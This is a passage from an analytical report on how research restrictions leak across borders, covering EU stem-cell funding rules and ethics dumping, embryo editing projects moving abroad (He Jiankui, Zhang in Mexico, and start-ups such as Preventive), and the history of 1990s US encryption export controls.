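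For other research, eligibility depends on where the work takes place. The programme cannot pay for an activity in a member state that forbids it, and it cannot pay anywhere for an activity that all member states forbid. For work outside the Union, participants must confirm that at least one member state would have allowed it. Research on a stem cell line derived in 2015 shows how this works:

| Where the research takes place | Can Horizon Europe pay for it? |
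|---|---|
| Germany | No, because the line is newer than the German cut-off date |
| A member state that permits the research | Yes, if it passes ethics review |
| A country outside the EU | Yes, if it passes ethics review and the local authorities approve it |

Applicants assess the ethics of their own project and confirm that they will follow the rules. The Commission or another EU funding body screens proposals with the help of outside experts, and every project that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells gets a fuller assessment. The funder can ask for copies of local approvals, check the project while it is running, and end it. The ethics duties apply to all organisations taking part, including foreign partners that pay their own costs. A European team therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a self-financed partner do the restricted step within the same project, though it could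 do so in a separate one.

The test of legality in one member state is easy to pass because the most permissive of 27 countries sets the standard. It is especially weak in fast-moving fields, where an activity may be so new that no country has legislated on it, which makes it legal everywhere. According to a statement to the Bundestag hearing in 2007, most EU countries still had no law on human embryonic stem cells nine years after scientists first derived them. This weakness does not affect the three excluded fields, because the ban on funding them does not depend on national law.

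### Ethics dumping

The EU's rule on work abroad is also a defence against "ethics dumping", doing research in a country with weaker rules or oversight because it would be unacceptable at home. The term usually refers to researchers from rich countries working in poorer ones, although Martin Cline's 1980 gene experiments in Israel and Italy followed the same pattern.

An EU-funded project called TRUST wrote the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, published in 2018, to prevent the export of unethical research to poorer countries. The code is based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under one article, researchers should not carry out a study in a poorer country if a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict it. They can make exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease not found in rich countries, but must justify them publicly. The code has no enforcement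 body. Its influence comes from funders, and the European Commission adopted it as a reference document for its own research programmes.

Three large trials of cervical cancer screening in India show why a simple legal test is not enough. They began around 2000 with money from the US National Cancer Institute and the Gates Foundation, and their comparison groups included about 140,000 women who were not offered screening. The American pathologist Eric Suba and colleagues counted at least 254 cervical cancer deaths in those groups by 2014. They argued that screening was already known to work and that no American ethics committee would have approved an unscreened group.

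Defenders replied that most Indian women had no access to screening, so the researchers took nothing away from them. The trials also showed that cheap tests could save lives. The dispute was about what researchers owe the people they study, which few statutes spell out. A rule that barred only studies illegal in some rich country would probably have allowed these trials, but the code's broader duty of care gives a reviewer grounds to object.

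### Criminal law or grant conditions

| | German criminal law | EU grant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone who contributes from Germany, whoever pays, and state-employed scientists abroad | Every participant in a funded project, wherever they work |
| Legal certainty | Clear for deriving cells; disputed until 2008 for using them | Applicants get a decision before the funded work starts |
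| Enforcement abroad | Depends on evidence from a country where the act is legal | The funder can inspect documents, refuse money or end the project |
| Effect on legal collaboration | Foreign partners refused joint work | Nobody risks prison, but a team may lose its grant |

Researchers cannot get around a criminal ban by using private money, but the ban is less useful if nobody can collect the evidence. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and they often apply the same rule to handing over evidence. If a German professor helps a Swedish laboratory to derive a stem cell line, the Swedish police have no crime to investigate. German prosecutors would have to build their case from emails, travel records and published papers found in Germany.

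A funder has more practical power while it is still paying, because it can demand documents without a foreign court's help. It loses that power when the money stops, as NIH found when it asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. Grant conditions can also deter legal research if applicants avoid topics that attract extra review. Nobody appears to have measured this for Horizon Europe, so the comparison of chilling effects rests mainly on the German complaints.

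### Whose law should decide?

The argument for extraterritorial rules is that a ban achieves little if the people it binds can commission the forbidden act abroad. The Ethikrat accepted a narrow version of this argument, concluding that Germany may restrict research to protect embryos abroad when someone in Germany helps to cause their destruction. It did not think Germany could police embryo research abroad in general. Any state may prosecute crimes such as genocide, because all states condemn them, but many democracies allow scientists to derive stem cells from embryos.

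Those countries also have a right to decide for themselves. Taupitz, one of the fourteen council members who favoured reform, distinguishes morality, which is meant to apply everywhere, from law, which rests on each state's sovereignty. This objection is strongest against the broad reading of the Stem Cell Act, under which a foreign scientist could have become a criminal in Germany for research that was legal at home. It is much weaker against a rule for people working in Germany, because Sweden can still allow the research and loses only German help with it.

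Sovereignty can also justify a strict rule that researchers can get around by working abroad. The statement to the 2007 hearing defended the Stem Cell Act on the ground that a parliament may set its own ethical limits, even if work abroad undercuts them. A harder question is whether the country may then use the results of that work. The nine council members who opposed changing the cut-off date feared that Germany would look as if it wanted the benefits of stem cell research while leaving the morally troubling part to others. Three of them added that using cells from embryos already destroyed might be defensible, but that planning to use new cells as they became available was not.

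Taupitz answers that making something and using it are different acts. He notes that fertility treatment in Germany relies on knowledge from destructive embryo research in other countries. He also doubts that the cut-off date saved any embryos, because laboratories everywhere wanted stem cells and could copy existing lines indefinitely. He is probably right about Germany, which bought only a small share of the world's cell lines, but a country that bought a large share would have more influence over how many embryos laboratories destroyed.

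A country has a stronger case for applying its research restrictions abroad when the harm could spread back to it, as an epidemic from a foreign laboratory could, because it is then protecting its own safety as well as its values. It still needs a legal connection to the foreign laboratory, such as the equipment the laboratory buys. The US rules on advanced chips rely on that kind of connection.

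## How have embryo editing projects moved between countries?

Very few embryo editing projects are known to have moved abroad to escape a rule. The only publicly known births from edited embryos happened in China, where health ministry rules already forbade the procedure. However, a New York doctor went to Mexico to complete a related treatment that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria. In 2025 two American start-ups were reported to be considering work abroad, Preventive in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bootstrap Bio in Honduras. Bootstrap Bio has since run out of money and closed, and Preventive does not appear to have started work in the UAE.

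Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a resulting child can pass the change on. No country explicitly permits it and most forbid it, so the field is a test of whether restrictions still leak abroad when countries widely agree on them.

### The American rules

Two budget clauses govern embryo editing in the United States. One of them, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, bars federal health funding for the laboratory work because researchers destroy the embryos they study. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) point out in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* that private money can pay for the same experiments, since no federal law bans them. Some states restrict embryo research, but many do not.

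The second clause, known as the Aderholt amendment, concerns pregnancies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, requires an application before anyone tests a new biological product on people. The trial can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, the yearly law that funds the FDA has forbidden it to accept an application in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Such an application is legally treated as never received, so the 30 days never start, and a clinic that went ahead would be running an illegal trial.

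Private funding gets a scientist around Dickey-Wicker but not around the Aderholt amendment, which withholds money from the regulator rather than the researcher. However, the amendment lapses unless Congress renews it every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it two weeks later, according to *What Rider?* in Biopolitical Times, the blog of a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Nita Lowey, a senior Democrat, called the clause a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case. Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until other committees wrote a proper law, which they have not done. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House included the clause again in the fiscal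 2027 funding bill it passed in June 2026.

Because privately funded embryo editing is legal in the United States, American scientists have had little reason to take it abroad, and foreign partners have sometimes brought their work to the United States. In 2017, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported editing human embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease. South Korean scientists supplied the editing tools and checked the results, but their country's law forbade them to edit embryos, so the Oregon team did the editing.

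### A mitochondrial procedure in Mexico

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a few genes of their own that children inherit from their mother. A Jordanian woman had a mutation in these genes that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system, and had lost two children to it. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York moved the chromosomes from her eggs into a donor's eggs, whose own chromosomes he had removed, and fertilised them with her husband's sperm. He created the embryos in New York and sent one to Mexico, which he told New Scientist had "no rules". A clinic there transferred it to the mother, who gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

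The pregnancy must have begun in the summer of 2015, months before Congress passed the Aderholt amendment, so the amendment can't have prompted this trip. But the FDA had claimed authority over such procedures since 2001, and its advisers had discussed in 2014 what evidence a trial would need. Going to Mexico let Zhang skip a review that became impossible only afterwards. When his company later asked to discuss an American trial, the FDA declined because of the amendment.

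In August 2017 the FDA wrote to Zhang that he could not legally use the technique on patients in the United States, or export the embryos, without its permission. It also objected that his company, Darwin Life, was still advertising the technique. The agency's complaint about exports depended on the embryo having been created in New York. It would have had much less to object to if Zhang had created the embryo in Mexico. No fine or prosecution appears to have followed.

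Mexico may also have had more rules than Zhang suggested. Two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued in 2017 that the procedure broke federal regulations, which allow research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility. This couple had conceived several times. If they are right, Zhang benefited from weak enforcement in Mexico rather than a permissive law.

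Other countries took up the technique. A clinic in Kyiv used it on infertile women, and Zhang went into business with the clinic to attract foreign patients. A Greek and Spanish team reported a birth in Greece in 2019. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 for serious mitochondrial disease, with a regulator approving each case, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight babies in July 2025. The Newcastle team is monitoring the children's health, while the parents of the boy born after the Mexican transfer declined routine further testing. A family that travels to avoid one country's regulator may end up with no long-term follow-up, which a count of displaced procedures would not include.

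### He Jiankui's American contacts

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden editing embryos for reproduction since 2003, though the rules carried no criminal penalty of their own. He was a Chinese scientist working in China with Chinese couples, and there is no sign that an American restriction pushed the project there.

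It is unclear how much Americans contributed to He Jiankui's embryo editing experiment. He Jiankui had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas under Michael Deem, a professor of bioengineering. Deem told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent, and that he had a "small stake" in He's two companies. STAT, a medical news site, later reported that a manuscript He submitted to a journal listed Deem as its senior author. Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any human research on the project. Rice opened an investigation in 2018 but has not published its findings, and Deem left the university in 2020. Only Deem's own account places him in China when participants consented, and nobody has publicly established what he did in designing or running the experiment.

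Other American scientists knew something about He's plans. Stanford reviewed three faculty members who had been in contact with him and concluded in 2019 that they had taken no part in his research and had raised concerns. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and objected by email, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies. None of these scientists had a clear legal duty to report what they knew, or an obvious authority to report it to.

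Provincial investigators said in January 2019 that He's team had included people from abroad, without naming them. Only Chinese scientists stood trial. That December a Shenzhen court convicted He of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. He was also banned for life from working in reproductive technology. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethics approval, and it confirmed the birth of a third edited child.

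China then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Science ministry guidelines from 2024 forbid clinical use of heritable editing. Chinese criminal law can also apply to what citizens do abroad, though prosecutors may drop a case if the maximum sentence is three years or less. A Chinese scientist who repeated the experiment in a permissive country could therefore face trial on returning home.

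He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and said in June 2025 that he planned to move to Austin, Texas, to continue working on embryo editing. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur and then his partner, said that China would not let him leave. Blocking a scientist's travel is a simpler way to keep research from moving abroad than any research rule, though few democracies would do it.

### Start-ups that looked abroad

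Three American companies announced or discussed plans to edit embryos in 2025. A fourth replaced one of them in March 2026.

| Company | Work considered abroad | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Reported interest in the UAE | Active, with nearly $30 million raised |
| Bootstrap Bio | Trials in Honduras, possibly only on adults | Closed in late 2025, out of money |
| Manhattan Genomics | No trial abroad announced | Stopped work in late 2025 after a dispute between founders |
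| Origin Genomics | None; it promises to work only in the US | Testing gene repair in cells in New York |

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has the most money. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was considering working in the UAE. According to Sharma's summary of the report in *This startup wants to edit embryos*, Preventive looked there because the United States bans embryo editing. That is too broad, because the company can lawfully edit embryos in a privately funded American laboratory. It would need to go abroad only to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and it says it will not begin human trials until it has established the technique is safe. No source reports that it has started work in the UAE.

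Bootstrap Bio's plans were less clear. Material for investors and an interview with its chief executive, Chase Denecke, mentioned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, but Alexander and Swetlitz could not tell whether the date referred to embryos or to the company's earlier idea of editing adults. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a podcast in which Denecke suggested testing adults in Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. Fattorini's *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (2025) reports that Próspera advertises its "flexible" rules to biotechnology companies. The zone's legal position is uncertain because the Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional.

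The company never reached that stage. Denecke told the Financial Times that the company had raised some money but could not raise more, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's October 2026 report. He said few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could make money.

Manhattan Genomics, which Tie founded with the biologist Eriona Hysolli, had planned to test its methods on monkeys or apes in early 2026. The founders disagree about why the company ended. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein's” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Hysolli said they split over a company Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. The Financial Times described a dispute about where the business should operate. Location may therefore have been part of the dispute, but neither founder has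 said that the Cayman company was meant for embryo work.

Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, is looking for a legal route in the United States. She has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to some treatments the FDA has not approved. The plan looks doubtful, because these laws were written for people who are already ill and a state cannot repeal a federal prohibition. In September 2026 the company was still testing its technology in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Companies may also wait for Congress to change the law. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for fertility treatment and deregulation might lead to looser rules.

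The law may have contributed to both closures, although neither followed an investigation, a fine or a refused application. Hysolli thinks regulatory uncertainty discourages investors, and one venture capital partner told the Financial Times that ethical concerns were keeping his firm out of the field for now.

### Does agreement between countries help?

Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed the policies of 106 countries. They found relevant laws, regulations, guidelines or treaties in 96 of them:

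| Policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Relevant documents, but no prohibition | 21 |
| No relevant documents found | 10 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |

Countries agreed much less about laboratory research. Of those that addressed it specifically, 23 prohibited editing embryos in the laboratory and 11 permitted it. That is why the Korean scientists could find a lawful partner in Oregon, and why Preventive doesn't have to leave California to do its first experiments.

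The UAE was among the five countries with possible exceptions. Interest in embryo editing there predated Preventive's. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who knew He Jiankui, told STAT in 2019 that a Dubai fertility clinic had written to He within two weeks of his announcement to ask for training in embryo editing.

The number of countries with bans is an imperfect measure of protection. In climate models, wide coverage reduces leakage, but an embryo editing service would be much cheaper to move than a steelworks. It needs a fertility clinic, a few specialists and patients willing to fly, and frozen embryos can be shipped separately. A single willing country could serve customers from everywhere, so bans in 71% of the surveyed countries do not cut leakage by 71%. They do make a suitable host country harder to find, because the places with the most experienced embryologists and gene-editing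 laboratories mostly forbid the procedure.

The survey also counted rules of very different strength. China's prohibition in 2018 was a ministry rule, and the American one is a yearly budget clause. The Chinese rule would have put China in the "prohibited" row before He Jiankui began his work, but he broke it.

The strongest international commitment is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty of the Council of Europe. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only if their aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. About 30 of the council's 46 members have ratified it. Britain found the treaty too strict, Germany found it too lenient, and neither joined. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped to draft it and were eligible to sign, but did not. China has not joined either.

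Members of the convention must punish violations in their own courts, and no international body prosecutes scientists. Couples who travel to a non-member country are largely outside the convention's reach. In practice, the convention mainly makes it hard for a member government to become a haven for embryo editing. EU funding rules also exclude heritable editing from grants.

A private rule may work better across borders than the treaty. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts holds patents on some of the most precise editing tools, and its written licences forbid using them to edit the human germline, meaning embryos, eggs and sperm. A company that signs such a licence must follow that condition in any country. The condition doesn't bind a clinic that uses the tools without a licence where no patent applies, and non-profit institutions need no written licence for their own internal research.

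### Why so few attempts are known

Some attempts may remain unknown. He Jiankui's project became public because a journalist found his trial documents and he wanted the publicity. The birth of the third child became clear only when the court ruled. A clinic whose edited embryos failed to implant would have good reason to keep quiet, although a successful one that wanted customers would have to tell somebody.

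Careful scientists have not tried this because it is technically difficult. The editing tool can cut in the wrong place or make the right change in only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can test only a few cells, so an embryo that passes may still contain harmful errors. The newest tools make fewer mistakes in ordinary body cells, but scientists have not tested them extensively in embryos. In May 2025 three societies for cell and gene therapy estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks and called for a ten-year moratorium.

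That explanation works poorly for people willing to take the risk with someone else's child. He Jiankui produced pregnancies from edited embryos in 2018 with a small team, older tools and almost no clinical experience. At a 2025 conference in California, Max Berry, the co-founder of a biotechnology company, said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. His estimate does not really conflict with the societies' because Berry was talking about producing a pregnancy, while the societies were talking about knowing whether it was safe.

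Medical demand is also tiny. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing offers something new only to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. There may be thousands of these couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few of them could pay for a private clinic abroad. Commercial interest therefore depends heavily on enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Scientists doubt that editing can enhance traits that depend on large numbers of genes.

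Mitochondrial replacement is a rough comparison for embryo editing. The Aderholt amendment blocks both in the United States, so it can't explain why doctors have used mitochondrial replacement in several countries while He Jiankui's editing project is still the only one known to have produced children. Mitochondrial replacement carries less stigma, Britain has made it lawful, and clinics have been able to sell it to infertile women, a much larger group than couples with rare mutations. Editing had none of these advantages, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from stigma, law or demand.

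A shortage of money looks like the best explanation for Bootstrap Bio's failure but the weakest for the whole period, since He Jiankui needed far less than Preventive has raised. The shortage is often a result of the other causes, because investors stay away partly over the technical risk, the law and the stigma.

The law has most clearly affected where projects go. Without the Aderholt amendment, Preventive would have less reason to look at the UAE. There is little evidence that the law alone prevented an attempt, but the risk of prison probably matters to anyone thinking of repeating He Jiankui's experiment in China. Stigma affects reputable scientists, who need colleagues, journals and university posts, more than it affects a privately funded founder, whom the attention may even help to raise money.

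These explanations can't be tested yet. Careful companies are unwilling to start a pregnancy until the technology is safer, so nobody can tell how many the law is holding back. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. If she is right, between 2028 and 2030 a company could have a technique it considers safe and the money to use it, while the American regulator could still be forbidden to read its application.

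## What happened when governments controlled the export of knowledge?

In the 1990s, American export controls slowed the sale of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, but did not keep the knowledge needed to build it inside the country. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Foreign companies developed their own products, and some American companies bought foreign expertise to avoid the rules. The controls still kept strong encryption out of the most widely distributed versions of popular software for several years, until the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

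An encryption method crosses borders more easily than an embryo editing project, which needs a clinic and patients. A programmer can write the method down in a few pages and email or post them abroad, or someone can memorize it and travel.

### How export law treats research

Under American law, sharing certain knowledge with a foreigner counts as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military applications, while the State Department controls weapons. "Technology" here means technical information, such as a design, rather than the product. Under BIS's current rule, *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code (human-readable program text) to a foreign person in the United States is an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

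BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. A professor in Ohio who shows a controlled design to a Chinese researcher may need a licence, as if the professor had posted it to China. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. According to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory, a release can consist of letting someone read the plans, discussing them aloud or giving hands-on training.

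Most university science falls outside these rules because of an exclusion for fundamental research. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describes this as research that scientists intend to publish, whether or not a journal accepts it. Suppose a foreign doctoral student in an American laboratory uses a machine with a controlled design. The controls don't cover the student's findings if the laboratory intends to publish them, but they do cover the machine's unpublished design documents. The laboratory may need a licence to show the student those documents, even if the student needs them for the publishable research. Merely operating the machine does not require a licence, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*.

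The exclusion also covers joint work with foreign institutions. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive American goods and technology only under a licence. BIS advises that scientists may collaborate with a listed institution without a licence as long as the work remains fundamental research, though they may need one to send it controlled equipment. The State Department's exclusion is narrower and covers only research at accredited universities in the United States, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*.

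Export controls on research depend more on whether the work is open than on its subject. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), the author of a doctoral thesis may need a licence to send it to a colleague overseas if the thesis did not come from fundamental research and is not readily available in the university library. These controls can keep equipment and unpublished know-how in the country, but not published ideas.

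In the 1990s, the export-control exclusions for fundamental research and publicly available material did not cover encryption software, so a scientist could need a licence to publish a program.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when the US government adopted a public standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that the government sought legal control over cryptographic research like the control it claimed over nuclear secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that an expert committee would recommend restraints on publication, but the committee proposed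 only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. The government turned instead to export controls, which it still had the power to impose.

The main public assessment of the controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances. The committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread, so the fair test is how long the controls delayed it.

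The export rules depended mainly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Under a 1992 agreement with industry, companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

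A 40-bit key soon offered little protection. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. That computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length DES used. But by 1998 a purpose-built machine costing $250,000 had found a 56-bit key too.

Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get licences for stronger encryption. But the government also claimed control over products that contained no encryption if they had a "socket" where users could insert their own.

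### Code on a disk and code on paper

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules made no sense, because they controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert a text into a short fingerprint that nobody can convert back. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added the hash function. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it or instructions in plain English. He sued, and the department then dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

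In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to export it restricts speech before it happens. The Constitution allows this only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

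The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that expression keeps its protection even when it also has a function. They confined their ruling to source code and expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the regulations before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court dismissed the case in April 2000 and sent it back to the lower court. The ruling is therefore not a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

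The export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 officials told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but needed a licence to export those programs on a diskette. MIT Press then published the source code of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with much longer keys than the rules allowed for export. It printed the book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, so a foreign reader could turn the pages back into software.

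The government did not challenge the book. A federal grand jury had been investigating PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, and dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the book was the reason, but they offer no direct evidence. The Commerce Department, which took over most encryption licensing in December 1996, continued to exempt printed code but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

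### Foreign partners and foreign products

American companies had several apparently legal ways around the controls. The National Research Council described how a company could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add encryption and resell it. A company could also work with independent partners abroad who used publicly known methods. In 1996 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software.

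*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, found that RSA, Sun Microsystems and the company that sold PGP had bought foreign expertise and left it abroad, which let them ship products from countries with looser controls. The survey reprints a 1998 report by a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advises the US government on trade. The subcommittee considered such arrangements "highly risky" under American law but not illegal in themselves. It concluded that US export policy had helped encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel develop their skills.

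Companies had to be careful about who did the work. A bank told the National Research Council that an American citizen who worked on its encryption software in England could "taint" the software and bring it under US controls.

These arrangements are the clearest leakage in the encryption case, because companies made them in response to the rules. It is harder to say how much of the wider foreign industry existed because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues counted it by updating an earlier survey:

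| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Products made in the UK | 119 | 139 |
| Products made in Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products made in Japan | 6 | 18 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than DES. Foreign firms also advertised that they were free from American rules. An Estonian company promised "no backdoors", and the Irish-British firm Baltimore Technologies sold a product that strengthened the 40-bit encryption in exported American browsers.

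The survey shows that foreign supply existed, but its growth figures are less reliable. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, and some may have been on sale for years. They did not count sales. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

Foreign products also varied in quality. In 1996 the National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for some of the products in the earlier survey and found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted one-character passwords. But it had no reason to think American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues later judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality.

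Much of this expertise would have existed without the controls. When the US government invited proposals for a successor to the encryption standard DES, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad. Hoffman and colleagues accept that the technology was not "slipping away from the United States", because skilled people already worked in many countries. We cannot calculate a leakage rate from the survey because nobody has estimated how many of the products foreigners would have made anyway.

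A better example of displacement is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. According to the subcommittee, Brokat broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue. The controls had helped a foreign competitor win business in banking software, which the United States did not want to restrict.

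### One list, many licensing offices

A country can reduce foreign supply by persuading other producers to adopt the same controls. During the Cold War, the United States did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which included Japan, Australia and most of western Europe. The members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and one member could block another's request for an exception.

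The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in the 1990s, with 33 members that included Russia and other former adversaries. Members agree on a list of items to control, but each decides which of its own exports to license. A member can therefore follow the list and still approve nearly every sale. By 1996 Germany was approving exports of 56-bit encryption to almost any country, while the United States was still demanding conditions. The subcommittee reported that German licences could take months, but German companies could promise delivery because they knew the licences would be approved.

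In December 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded Wassenaar's members to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, which implied controls on anything stronger. Countries such as Denmark had no such controls before. Then reports about ECHELON, an American and British network for intercepting communications, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. Governments that had agreed to these controls now wanted their citizens to have strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports between members and to close trading partners.

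Wassenaar also left out some producers. Estonia was not yet a member, and the Estonian company told customers that its country's laws allowed it to export strong encryption almost anywhere. Even universal membership would not have solved the problem, because foreign governments gained little from keeping their own companies' messages readable by the NSA.

### The relaxation of 2000

The United States loosened its controls in stages:

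| Date | What became easier to export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| 1997 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop "key recovery", a way to retrieve the keys |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products more generally |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review |
| July 2000 | Products for the EU and several other countries, without a licence |

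The National Research Council had recommended in 1996 that the government gradually relax the controls without abolishing them, and that it make DES products easy to export. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy. Pressure grew as internet commerce increased demand for encryption and more programmers shared their source code openly. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees. Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy that September, before the full House could vote, so the administration kept its legal authority over exports.

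The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, describes the remaining encryption controls as a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern". The controls had shifted from the strength of the product to the identity of the customer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), published encryption code still had to meet extra conditions to be exempt.

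### Did the controls buy time?

The controls seem to have slowed the spread of encryption, although they are usually judged a failure because foreign companies could make the same products. They did fail to prevent foreign supply, as the survey and the PGP book show. But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, email program or operating system, and American companies made most of those. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from a non-American company. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the spread of encryption because foreign vendors had not filled the gap.

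The best evidence of a delay comes from two versions of the same browser. Netscape sold a boxed version with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, and offered a download limited to exportable strength. Netscape had the stronger technology, so the rule explains why the download was weaker. Even in the United States, many more people used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft supplied Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which users could replace if they knew how. American law let companies sell any encryption at home, but about half their sales were abroad and supporting two versions was expensive.

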